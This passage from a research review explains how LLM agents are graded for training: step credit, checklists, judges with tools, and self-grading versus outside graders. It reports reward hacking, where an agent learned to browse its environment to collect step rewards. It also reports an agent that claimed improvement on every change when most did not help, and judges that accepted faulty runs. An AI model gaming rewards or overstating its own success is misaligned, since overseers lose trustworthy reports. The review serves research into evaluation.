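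Shi and colleagues sorted the remaining errors by cause. On file tasks, DeepSeek misread what the tools returned in about 56% of its errors and reasoned wrongly from correct evidence in about 37%. It rarely skipped a needed tool call or chose the wrong tool. In one case, the agent had to move every file that had a duplicate into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found all the duplicates and considered the correct reading of the instruction, then accepted the run because the agent's reading seemed defensible. In another, the agent added an irrelevant line to a program instead of fixing its bug. The judge studied that line at length and never checked the part that contained the bug.

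Access to tools didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on web research and slides, but its score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. With a different program controlling its tool use, GPT-5-mini did worse on broad web searches than it had without tools. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, as GPT-5-mini's average rose from 72.4 to 76.0 at a medium setting but dropped to 73.8 at a high one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini with them, so a stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Some of the test sets are small, with only 24 runs for text documents, so differences of a few points mean little there.

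The extra checking takes money and time. Shi and colleagues limited their main test of judges with tools to two models because of the expense, though they give no price per verdict. The judge makes several calls instead of one, and in a test with DeepSeek its scores rose when it had more turns to investigate. The operator also has to preserve or rebuild the state the agent left behind, which for the office tasks meant a separate cloud machine for every run.

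A live shop could avoid the rebuilding by letting the judge query the order database as soon as the run ends, before anyone else changes the order. That access should be read-only so that the judge can't issue refunds. The judge would also need the trajectory to check steps that the database doesn't record. For the kettle's delivery date, it should consult the courier's tracking record rather than the order page that misled the agent.

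## Does it help to grade steps or checklists instead of the whole run?

A judge that grades a whole run returns one verdict, however long the run is. If an agent takes 50 steps and fails, the verdict doesn't show which step caused the failure, and GRPO makes all 50 less likely.

In the earlier example of four kettle runs, each correct escalation got an advantage of +0.58 and the mistaken refund got −1.73. If the agent opened the same order page three times in one of the successful runs, the two wasted lookups would also get +0.58. Reading the refund policy in the failed run would get −1.73. Some of this averages out over many groups, because useful steps tend to appear more often in successful runs. But an agent that is new to a task may have no successful runs. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the household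 tasks of ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In the first round of training, every rollout failed in 9 of the 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of the 16 WebShop groups, so the outcomes provided no training signal for those groups.

Developers have tried to get more information from each run by scoring every step or checking the run against a list of criteria.

### How a judge can score a step

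*TRIAGE* (2026) has a language model assign each step one of four roles, and each role carries a fixed credit.

| Role | Credit | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | +1 | Escalating the late request |
| Useful exploration | +0.5 | Opening the order page for the first time |
| No progress | −0.1 | A harmless call that changes and reveals nothing |
| Regression | −0.5 | Issuing the wrong refund, or opening the same page again |

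The judge reads up to five steps before and after the one it is classifying, but doesn't see whether the run succeeded. The training program then adds the credit c to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

A(step) = A(run) + λ·c

On ALFWorld and WebShop, λ is 0.2. In the kettle example, a wasted lookup in the successful run falls from +0.58 to +0.48, and reading the policy in the failed run rises from −1.73 to −1.63. These are small corrections, and the outcome still determines the sign. The roles matter most when all the runs in a group end the same way. The GRPO advantage is then zero, so the wasted lookup gets −0.1 and the escalation +0.2. (A final normalization across the batch changes these numbers but not their order.)

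Fan and colleagues use a commercial *decision model*, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. It reads the log of a run and estimates, for each step, the probability p that the step made progress. The step's credit is

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all steps in the group. On ALFWorld, the program adds this credit to the advantage at full weight, so it can outweigh the outcome. A step that scores 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets +2, enough to make it more probable even in most failed runs.

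### Replaying the run with one step changed

No benchmark comes with a correct credit for every step, so researchers need another way to check these scores. One is to restore the environment to the moment before a step, have the agent do something else, and see how often it goes on to succeed. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, does this on ALFWorld with four alternatives to each step:

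credit = p(original action) − average of p(alternative) over the four alternatives

Here p is the chance that the agent completes the task after taking the action. The agent also has to repeat the original action, because the original run may have failed through bad luck later.

In a sandbox, the shop could restore the kettle case to the moment before the mistaken refund and run each option 16 times. Say the agent never succeeds after issuing the refund, but succeeds 16 times after escalating, 12 times after opening the courier's tracking page, and 4 times each after rereading the policy or asking the customer a question. The alternatives succeed in 36 of 64 runs, or 56%, so the refund gets a credit of −0.56. That credit depends on these four alternatives and on this agent, since a more careful agent might recover from the refund more often.

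Zhang used replay to check two kinds of step score on runs by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One comes from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which rates each step −1, 0 or 1. The other, *implicit credit*, needs no separate judge and measures how probable the action is under a model that is given the run's outcome.

The judge's scores agreed with replay slightly better than chance. The median rank correlation within a run was 0.114, where 0 means no relation, and randomly rearranging the scores would rarely produce a value that high (p = 0.0024). For implicit credit, the median was 0.019, which is consistent with chance. Zhang also compared each run's correlation with that of a single stored random shuffle, and there the judge's median advantage was only 0.026, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.266. These results support a weak relation for the judge and leave implicit credit undecided. They don't show that step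 credit fails in general, and Zhang explicitly declines to claim this.

Replay is also an imperfect reference. Zhang repeated it with two independent sets of continuations, 27,520 in total, covering 172 steps. The credits from the two sets had a linear correlation of 0.736 but a rank correlation of only 0.330 across all steps, probably because most steps barely affect the outcome, so their order is mostly noise. Even with 16 continuations per action, Zhang could distinguish the credit from zero for only 3 of the 172 steps. Within single runs, the median rank correlation was higher, at 0.600, although the correlation was undefined for 14 of the 43 runs because of ties. Some of the judge's apparent weakness may therefore come from noise in the replay, which used only three continuations per action in the main test of the judge.

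A step score might still be useful for deciding where to go back and try again. For 30 failed runs, Zhang used each score to pick one of four places to resume, then used replay to choose the best alternative action there. With the place picked by implicit credit, the agent succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than when it repeated its original action at the same place. But it succeeded only 3.3 percentage points more often than when it resumed at a random place (interval −2.1 to 13.3). The judge's advantage over random places was similar, at 3.5 percentage points. Trying a better action clearly helped, but it remains unclear whether the scores found better places to try one.

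### Step scores have still improved training

*TRIAGE* and Fan et al. report much more encouraging results from training with step scores. The table compares success rates after training on outcomes alone and with step credit added.

| Step credit | Agent's model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRIAGE* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.6% → 87.5% | 70.1% → 77.2% |
| *TRIAGE* | Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | 45.2% → 56.4% | 37.5% → 55.9% |
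| Fan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 66.3% → 90.0% | 59.1% → 72.2% |

Both methods include the environment's true success label in the reward, so neither is label-free. Fan and colleagues also tell the decision model whether the run succeeded. A deployed refund agent would have to use a judge's verdict instead of the true label, and neither paper tests what happens when that verdict is sometimes wrong.

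These gains are compatible with the weak correlations in Zhang's experiment, even setting aside that the judges were different. Replay measures how much a step changed the chance of success compared with particular alternatives. A score that ranks steps poorly by that measure can still improve training, for instance by discouraging actions that are nearly always useless. This seems to be much of what happened on ALFWorld. The agents trained by Fan and colleagues mostly visited new places, while those trained on outcomes alone spent more of their steps returning to places they had already searched. *TRIAGE* shortened completed runs by 10% on ALFWorld and 15% on WebShop, and most of its gain came from penalizing regressions. Removing that penalty lowered its ALFWorld score from 87.5% to 81.4%, while removing the exploration bonus lowered it only to 85.8%.

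The four roles helped somewhat more than a plain progress score. When the same judge rated each step from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a role, the 7B model reached 84.8% on ALFWorld and 72.1% on WebShop. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts, reached 87.8% on ALFWorld without a judge, about the same as *TRIAGE*. It relies on states recurring, which happens often in a small simulated house but much less often in tasks where every search returns different documents.

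The gain depended on the quality of the judge. When the judge didn't reason before answering, the 7B model scored 76.8% on ALFWorld and 65.4% on WebShop, below outcome-only training. On 135 steps labelled by people, both versions of the judge were good at finding regressions in failed runs, but in successful runs the reasoning judge had an F1 score of 86% for regressions and the other only 29%. The weaker judge was therefore missing mistakes in successful runs, which outcome rewards also miss.

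Fan and colleagues also tried replacing the decision model with a simple rule that scored each step 1 or 0. A step scored 1 if it was valid, had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step with the same result. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded in 11% of episodes in familiar rooms, compared with 37% when rewarded for outcomes alone and 72% with the decision model. Each figure comes from one run. A refund agent rewarded for every new record it opens could similarly learn to browse the database.

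Even good step scores can teach the wrong behavior if the program compares different kinds of steps with each other. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low while its searches score high. If the program compares every step with the group average, the agent learns to search more and buy less, although it can't complete the task without buying something. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases with purchases and searches with searches. An inexperienced refund agent might similarly learn to avoid refunds altogether if most of its refunds were mistakes.

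### Finding the right step for the wrong reason

A judge can also explain what was wrong with a step, which is useful if the agent stores the explanation as a lesson for later tasks. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,131 such critiques of data-analysis agents and of customer-service agents working on the retail tasks of *τ-bench*. The judges rated each step without seeing what happened later, while the people checking the critiques could read the whole run.

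| Judge | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 27% | 13% |

These percentages are calculated from the published counts. The paper's summary gives slightly better figures for its strongest judge, about 88% for finding the right step and 65% for the reasoning.

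Finding the right step may be enough for a step reward, because training uses only a number. When the agent stores the judge's feedback in memory, the judge's reason matters too. If the judge correctly flags the late kettle refund but objects to the customer's tone rather than the delivery date, the agent stores a lesson that won't keep it from repeating the mistake.

Pisupati and colleagues had people check only the errors that judges had flagged, so the percentages don't measure how many errors the judges missed. But in the same collection of runs, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning correctly flagged 362 steps as containing errors, while Qwen3 correctly flagged 216. Qwen3 therefore seems to have missed at least 146 errors, even though its percentages in the table are slightly better.

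Some benchmarks do measure missed errors by inserting a mistake into a run and asking the judge to find it, but the insertion can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined one set of household runs in which the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted mistake. A rule that always picked the last step with reasoning found the mistake 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Small judges trained on these labels also scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while judges without this training lost at most 9.

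On another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time located 66% of inserted mistakes but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48% of the inserted mistakes and 55% of the natural ones. A team testing its step judge should therefore include natural mistakes from its own agent as well as inserted ones.

### Per-turn rewards that made a service agent worse

Giving a small reward for each sensible action can go wrong, although it seems safer than giving one reward at the end. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained two models on the airline tasks of *τ-bench*, with labels available throughout. For each task, the benchmark supplied the correct final database state and a list of correct tool calls.

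The original scheme gave 1.0 for a tool call that matched the list, 0.3 for any call that only read information, 0.1 for other changes to the database, and small penalties for errors and duplicates. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, succeeded on 58% of the test tasks before training, 54% after training with these rewards, and 68% after training with a reward for the outcome alone. The reported loss of 14 points is the difference between the two training runs.

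One problem was that read-only calls were almost equally common in successful and failed runs (50.1% and 50.0%), so they didn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. The reward for these calls was also too small. After GRPO-style normalization, it added only about 0.05 to a read-only call's advantage, while the failure of the run could subtract 0.87. In failed runs, training therefore discouraged the calls that the scheme was meant to reward.

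The sparse outcome reward happened to avoid some of this. It produced no training signal at 27.5% of turns, mostly routine ones, and most of its signal fell on turns where some rollouts made the correct call and others didn't. Adding the per-turn rewards produced signal at many of the routine turns, and 26.5% of the signal then went to calls that were weak predictors of success.

Modecrua and colleagues repaired the scheme in steps:

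1. Sort the turns of many rollouts by type, such as matching calls, lookups and errors.
2. Measure how strongly each type correlates with success.
3. Set its reward accordingly, with zero for types that show no clear relation.
4. Check that the resulting advantages still have the intended sign, and repeat if they don't.

The repaired scheme cut the reward for lookups from 0.3 to 0, and for database changes that weren't on the list from 0.1 to −0.1. It also gave the outcome less weight on early turns. With this scheme, the larger model reached 69.5%, which is 15.5 points better than with the original rewards but only 1.5 points (three of the 200 test conversations) better than with the outcome reward. The smaller model reached 66.7%, compared with 64.6% with the outcome reward.

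Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the run with outcome rewards, rather than to the per-turn rewards. They attribute another 25% to the diluted training signal and only 5% to advantages with the wrong sign, although they present the wrong signs as the cause in the paper's summary. The experiment shows that plausible step rewards can be uninformative, but it gives a poor estimate of how much harm they do.

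The repair also depends on labels, because step 2 requires knowing which runs succeeded. The analysis used 5,952 rollouts. A shop could try the repair on a smaller graded sample, but fifty old refund cases would give only rough correlations, especially for rare actions.

### Many criteria, one reward

A rubric can also provide detail without assigning a separate reward to each step. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method based on checklists. For each turn of a conversation, GPT-5 reads a reference run and writes yes-or-no questions about what the agent should do. Each item has a weight, a pass condition and a pointer to the part of the reference run it came from. An item can depend on others. At the refund desk, for example, "escalates the late request" might count only after "finds the delivery date".

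During training, a smaller model reads the new run after every step and decides which items the agent has satisfied. If the weights for a turn add up to 1, an agent that satisfies items worth 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.6 for that turn. The program then averages the scores over all turns. Items can also be mandatory, in which case the conversation ends early if the agent fails one.

Zhang and colleagues compared assigning this reward to the whole run, to each turn and to each step. Step rewards produced the fastest early improvement, but training later collapsed. With whole-run rewards, improvement was slower at first but continued. They attribute the difference to random errors by the judge and the simulated tools. These errors partly cancel in a total but affect training directly when every step has its own reward. They therefore keep the detailed criteria but combine them into one reward.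 They expect step rewards to become more practical as judges become more accurate.

CM2 improved an 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of tool-use tasks.

| Benchmark | Imitating the training runs | Checklist rewards | The model that served as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn tasks | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

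The agent surpassed its own judge on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that a model can check narrow criteria for tasks it couldn't complete as well itself. But the table compares checklist rewards with imitation, not with a single verdict on each run, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the checklist and how much from reinforcement learning.

CM2 also needs a good reference run for every training conversation. Zhang and colleagues started with 310,000 synthetic conversations and kept about 30,000 after filtering. Writing a checklist costs only about ten cents, but it has to be based on a reference run, and a new refund request doesn't have one.

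### Building a checklist from the task itself

*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does not need a reference. The system works on open-ended office tasks, such as writing a weekly report from several spreadsheets, and receives only the task, its files and a few first attempts.

Three language-model reviewers list the task's requirements before seeing any attempts, then revise their lists after reading the attempts. The system divides the requirements into *tests*, which the result must pass, and *rubrics*, which grade its quality. A builder turns each requirement into a repeatable check, using code where possible and a model's judgment otherwise. Every check returns its evidence. For example, if the report gives a completion rate of 92% but the spreadsheet shows 78%, the check recalculates the rate and returns both numbers.

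The system then looks for flaws in its checks by creating results that should pass, results with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label these results without seeing the checks. If a check's result differs from the label, the builder can repair the check, but the repair must not make the checks wrong on any case they already got right. For the refund desk, a useful near miss would be a kettle delivered 34 days ago on an order updated yesterday. A check that read the "last updated" date would wrongly accept a refund and need repair.

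After this testing, the system freezes the checks and uses them to guide a revision of the agent's work. It generates three candidates and has the reviewers rank them. One is a plain attempt made from the task alone, one is revised using the checks, and one gets other guidance but not the checks. Either of the last two can replace the plain attempt only if it ranks higher and doesn't fail any test that the plain attempt passes. Freezing the checks ensures that a better score within a round comes from a better result rather than an easier test. (Whether a rubric should change as the agent improves is a separate problem.)

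The share of tasks the agent passed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on WorkBuddy Bench Office, a set of 50 office tasks, and from 78.4% to 83.7% on Claw-Eval. No model weights changed, so these gains come from better revision and selection. The system makes many more model calls than a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues don't compare it with other ways of using the same amount of compute.

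They also compared the checks with the benchmarks' own graders. The checks didn't reverse the grader's ordering in 82.3% of candidate pairs on WorkBuddy and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. This is a weaker result than ordering those pairs correctly. If ties count as not reversed, a reward that gave every candidate the same score would reach 100%. The measure also ignores how good the work is, so two wrong refunds can be in the right order. And it uses the share of checks each candidate passed, while the system chose its final result using the reviewers' rankings, so it doesn't directly measure the choice that produced the gains.

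### What a checklist gains and what it misses

The case for splitting a verdict into parts is that narrow questions are easier to answer and audit. When a model judges whether the agent handled a request well, a polite reply can raise the score. A narrower question, such as how many days passed between delivery and the refund request, has an answer that the model can look up and a person can verify. Mohammadi's refund-desk experiment supports this, since the same judge, with the same access to every step, found more of the hidden faults when it had to check each step against the procedure.

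The same experiment also shows the main weakness. The judge usually missed invented promises, which no step of the procedure covered. A whole-run judge might notice something nobody thought to list. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their testing can't detect a requirement that none of the reviewers proposed. The labels used to test the checks also come from language models, so if all the models misunderstand the refund policy, the system treats the mistake as correct and keeps it.

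An agent can also satisfy most of a checklist without achieving the goal. Suppose the refund desk gives 0.2 each for verifying the customer, opening the order, reading the policy, making the right decision and replying politely. The late refund scores 0.8, because the agent did everything except make the right decision. A correct escalation with a curt reply also scores 0.8, so GRPO would treat the two runs as equally good. Giving the decision more weight would help, but it is safer to require the right decision and give zero to any run without it. CM2's mandatory items and Reward Engine's tests both serve this purpose.

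Too many strict conditions create the opposite problem, which is that good runs fail. If a judge answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect run has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten. Averaging the ten answers would instead give that run an expected score of 0.95. The shop therefore needs to make only the most important conditions strict, preferably ones that code can check, and average the rest.

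Finer grading also costs more, though how much depends on the design. CM2 calls its judge after every step, so a 50-step run takes 50 calls. The decision model of Fan and colleagues scores all the steps of a run in one request, and scoring 128 runs costs about 12 cents. Building and testing the criteria costs extra. A refund desk could write one checklist and reuse it for thousands of similar requests, while an agent that does a different office task each day would need a new checklist for each task.

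## Should the agent grade itself or be graded by another model?

Single verdicts, step scores and checklists all need a grader, and the most readily available one is the model that did the work. Letting an agent grade itself has some of the same problems as letting students mark their own exams, but grades can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to who gives them.

### Three differences between graders

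Suppose the shop stops using the refund agent's own verdicts and has a larger model from another company read each transcript. If the grades get better, the improvement has three possible explanations. The new grader is a different model, so it may not repeat the agent's mistakes. It also grades from a finished transcript, while the agent grades within a conversation that contains its own reasoning. Finally, it is more capable, so it may be better at reading order records.

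These differences can vary independently. The agent's own model can grade a fresh transcript with the reasoning removed, or query the order database before it grades. An outside model can be weaker than the agent, or see only the final reply. Majority voting is also self-evaluation, and its only evidence is the model's own final answers.

To test whether the grader's identity matters, one could have two equally capable models each grade both models' runs, using the same transcripts and instructions. The main experiments on agents change two or three things at once, so they give better evidence about what a grader needs to see than about which model should do the grading.

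### What self-grading saves

A team that grades with the agent's own model doesn't have to license, deploy or test another one, and the extra computation can be small. In *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agent reviews its own steps in one additional call at the end of each run. Runs in the paper's audit averaged 10 to 13 steps.

Self-grading can also take a lot of compute. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent that compares its own attempts in pairs, which takes 20 comparisons for eight failed attempts at one task. The comparisons lengthened training by about 20%, or roughly an extra day on 64 GPUs, since the runs took six to eight days.

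Privacy is another argument for self-grading. A refund transcript contains the customer's name, email address and purchases, and self-grading doesn't send them to a second company. This matters most if the shop runs the agent on its own hardware, because the provider of a hosted model would receive the data anyway.

Supporters also point out that the agent knows what it was trying to do, so it can tell a deliberate detour, such as opening an old order to confirm the customer's address, from an aimless one. But any grader that reads the transcript can see the agent's written plan, and a fresh copy of the agent's model can't see plans that the agent didn't write down. Knowing the intention doesn't help with the kettle mistake either, because the agent meant to follow the thirty-day rule and got the date wrong.

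Sometimes no better judge than the agent itself is available. A company that trains one of the most capable models can't use a much stronger one to grade it, and a small business may be allowed to use only one model with customer data.

### When the grader makes the same mistakes

The main argument against self-grading is that the agent and the grader may misread the same things. Suppose the shop receives 100 late refund requests, and the agent grants 30 of them because it misreads the delivery date. The shop tries two graders that each misread 30 of the 100 records. The first grader's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, while the second misreads the same 30 records as the agent.

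| | Unrelated mistakes | Same mistakes as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds accepted | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Correct escalations rejected | 21 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Both graders are 70% accurate, but the second accepts every run. Its rewards are therefore all equal and give GRPO no training signal, and an agent that stores approved runs in memory would keep all 30 failed runs. So a grader's accuracy on other agents' runs doesn't show how well it will catch this agent's failures.

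A self-grader usually falls between these extremes. Like repeated voting, a second reading can catch a chance mistake but probably not one caused by a confusing page layout.

A second problem is *self-preference*, a grader's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Park and Choi (2026) summarize the early evidence in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that language-model judges tend to prefer output similar to their own. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models can recognize text they wrote, and that their preference for it rises roughly linearly with their ability to recognize it. These experiments compared pairs of fixed responses, so they don't show how strongly a model favors its own work when it grades a long run with many tool calls.

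A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If it picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons and that answer does better on independent tests in 70% of them, the model may be judging correctly. If its answer does better in only 60%, correct judgment doesn't explain the other ten percentage points. Favoritism could explain them, but so could a failure to notice errors that the model tends to make itself. Hiding who wrote each answer might reduce favoritism, but it wouldn't help the model notice those errors.

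The damage also depends on how the system uses the grades. In GRPO, all the rollouts in a group come from the same model. If self-preference raises every grade by 0.2, the group average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. Leniency does more harm when the system compares each run with a fixed pass mark, as it does when deciding what to store in memory. It also matters with yes-or-no verdicts, where a little leniency can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

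### Agents that score their own moves

*S³Gym* is the largest self-grading benchmark in this literature, with 116,117 graded steps from seven text-based games. Four are text versions of Minesweeper, Tetris, Snake and Plants vs. Zombies. In Chess, the agent must determine the exact positions of pieces on a large board. In Nullify, it solves an arithmetic puzzle, and in Trust Evolution, it repeatedly decides whether to cooperate with an opponent or cheat.

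Each agent plays 30 practice games under lenient rules, such as two extra lives in Minesweeper. After every three practice games, it plays three test games under stricter or harder conditions, and nothing from the test games enters its memory. The benchmark compares two kinds of memory, the raw history of past games and a summary that the agent writes. Seven models played all seven games with each kind of memory, for a total of 98 runs.

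With every action, the agent writes the score it thinks the action deserves. The table shows how often that score and the game's hidden score agreed on whether a step earned anything. The last two columns are shares of all steps.

| Game | Agreement | Agent expected a reward, none came | Agent expected none, a reward came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Snake | 88% | 11% | 1% |
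| Tetris | 85% | 15% | under 1% |
| Nullify | 83% | 17% | under 1% |
| Minesweeper | 82% | 6% | 12% |
| Trust Evolution | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| Chess | 50% | 37% | 14% |

The higher agreement figures overstate how well the agents predict reward, because many steps in these games earn nothing. If 90% of steps earn nothing, an agent that always predicts zero will match the game's reward 90% of the time. On chess, agreement is no better than a coin toss. A chess answer can look complete with several pieces in the wrong place. In Trust Evolution, the reward depends on an opponent whose strategy the agent can't see. In five of the seven games, the agents overestimated the reward more often than they underestimated it.

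The agents also misjudged how much a move was worth. The benchmark rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and measures the average difference. It is 0.04 in Tetris but 0.88 in Plants vs. Zombies, the game with the highest agreement. (The rescaling uses the most extreme scores, so a few outliers could account for much of that.)

These figures support only limited conclusions about graders in general, because the agent writes its score together with the action, before it receives the result. Its score is therefore a forecast, whereas a grader that reads the finished run can base its score on what happened next. The refund agent would be forecasting in the same way if it rated its decision to issue a refund before it received the payment service's response.

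### Accurate scores did not lead to better play

*S³Gym* found essentially no relation between how accurately agents score their own moves and how much they learn from them. It divided practice into blocks of three games and measured, for each block, how often the agent's scores agreed with the game and how much the agent's test result changed afterward. The correlation between the two was −0.010. Using the accuracy of the score's size instead of agreement gives −0.018. Minesweeper had the strongest positive correlation with agreement, at only 0.071.

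With 98 runs of ten blocks each, there are about 980 pairs of measurements, so chance would typically move a correlation by up to 0.06 in either direction. A strong relation between the two measurements is therefore unlikely. But both are imperfect, so good judgment may still have helped.

The test results are noisy because each one averages only three games, and the change between two results contains the noise of both. If luck caused nine tenths of the variance in these changes, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.2 × √0.1, or about 0.06, which would be hard to detect. Agreement is also an odd measure of judgment, because an agent that earns nothing in a block and expects nothing has perfect agreement, even though the block contains no successes to learn from.

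The agents could also learn without relying on their scores. The raw history shows the board after each move, so an agent can see that the snake hit a wall whatever score it gave the move. A refund transcript may not show that the refund was wrong. The correlation therefore doesn't show that grading errors are harmless when the grade is the only evidence of success. A more direct test would give half the agents the true scores and the other half their own, with everything else the same.

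The result does support the narrower claim that an agent can recognize good moves without learning to play better. To improve, it also has to turn what it noticed into a rule it can apply. In Trust Evolution, GPT-5.5 summarized its practice games with the advice to always cheat when the payoffs consistently favor cheating, and this worked much better than the raw history. In Plants vs. Zombies, the same model wrote sensible advice about early defense and covering threatened lanes, but its test score fell from 38.67 to 32.33. The advice was too general to apply to particular zombies in particular lanes. Across the 49 combinations of model and game, summaries led to more improvement in 25 and raw histories in 21, with three ties.

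### Training on self-graded experience

In a separate experiment, *S³Gym* trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on practice games that the model played and graded itself. It then tested 19 successive versions of the model with no history or summary in the prompt.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Evolution | 0 | Average 8.7, peak 30 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 23 | 6 in every version |
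| Chess | 0 | 0.07 in the last version |
| Snake | 0 | 1 in three versions, then back to 0 |
| Minesweeper, Nullify, Tetris | 0 | 0 |

The peak of 30 overstates the typical gain in Trust Evolution, but 18 of the 19 versions beat the original model. The three games that stayed at zero may have produced too few successes to learn from.

In Plants vs. Zombies, the score dropped to 6 after the first update and stayed there, which suggests that the model had settled into a single way of playing. An operator without access to the true scores could easily have missed this and kept training. Possible causes include inaccurate self-grades and the difference between the lenient practice rules and the strict test rules. *S³Gym* doesn't compare training on self-grades with training on true scores, so it can't separate these causes.

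The pattern is the opposite of what self-grading accuracy would predict. Among the seven models in the main experiment, agreement was highest in Plants vs. Zombies and second lowest in Trust Evolution. But Qwen3-8B wasn't one of those models, so its agreement may have been different.

### Three graders for one agent

Park and Choi compare the agent's own verdict with those of a judge that reads its work and a grader that measures the result. Their paper is a pilot by independent researchers, with three runs of six cycles for each grader, but it addresses the choice more directly than usual.

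The agent edits a website to increase signups. In each cycle it makes one change, and a grader decides whether to keep it. If the grader rejects the change, the system restores the previous version. A simulator simulates visitors and calculates their chance of signing up from the page size, the text length, the number of signup steps and whether there is a clear button to start. The agent can't reach the simulator, and Park and Choi checked this at the start of every run.

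Park and Choi tested these graders:

- **The agent's own verdict.** The system keeps a change if the agent edited the files and explained why the change would help.
- **A stronger model.** It reads the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions tell it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make the page heavier.
- **A grounded evaluator.** It keeps a change only if the simulated signups went up.

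The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes didn't increase signups. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Signup figures are averages over three runs, and the starting average was about 33.

| Grader | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95 | 77 |
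| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100 | 87 |
| Grounded evaluator | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113 | 113 |

In one run in which the agent graded itself, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a line about other customers, an email field and a quotation from a named user. It expected each to help, but signups fell to 91.

The stronger model was more critical, but 44% of the changes it kept reduced signups. It approved a new header with a list of benefits, and signups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It also rejected three changes that would have helped. With so few cycles, its verdicts are hard to distinguish from chance. The grounded evaluator's perfect record is expected because it uses the same measurement that defines success.

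To find out why the stronger model failed, Park and Choi gave the agent a second task with five visible requirements, such as an email field, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now made no false acceptances, although 17% of its acceptances were wrong in an earlier version of this test, where the program had cut off part of the judge's input. The files for the second task contained everything the judge needed, whereas on the first task it could measure the size of a page but couldn't determine how much size mattered to visitors. Half of the changes that the self-verdict accepted were still unproductive, because nothing checked the agent's claims.

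One could object that the simulator was built to make plausible changes fail. Park and Choi reply that real websites behave similarly. By some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible don't improve the measured result in large online experiments. This supports the general pattern but not the exact rates, which depend on the weights in the simulator. The definition of failure also changed from the original plan, which counted only changes with exactly zero effect. Under that definition, all three graders would have had a failure rate of zero.

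The experiment is weak evidence against self-evaluation by a careful model. The self-verdict was the agent's claim about its own change, made without a separate review. The stronger model differed from the agent in identity, ability, instructions and input, and no condition had a fresh copy of the agent's model read the same files. The comparison between the stronger model and the grounded evaluator is more informative, because it shows that a capable outside judge can fail when what it reads doesn't contain the evidence of success.

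Much of the refund agent's work resembles the second task, because a judge with the right records can check the policy and the delivery date. Judging whether the customer will shop there again is more like the first task.

### Self-judgment as a small correction

Self-grading has worked better when it adds detail to an outcome that something else has already verified. In Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR), by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, a coding agent makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and tests determine which attempts pass. The agent's current model then compares pairs of failed attempts and decides which made more useful progress. It sees the correct fix and the attempts' actions and results, but not the agent's reasoning.

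For each pair, the model names a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. A statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a score s for each attempt, so that the chance of attempt i beating attempt j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The program rescales the scores, ignores small differences and converts the rest into a bonus between −0.15 and +0.15. A passing attempt still gets 1, so no failed attempt can score higher than a passing one.

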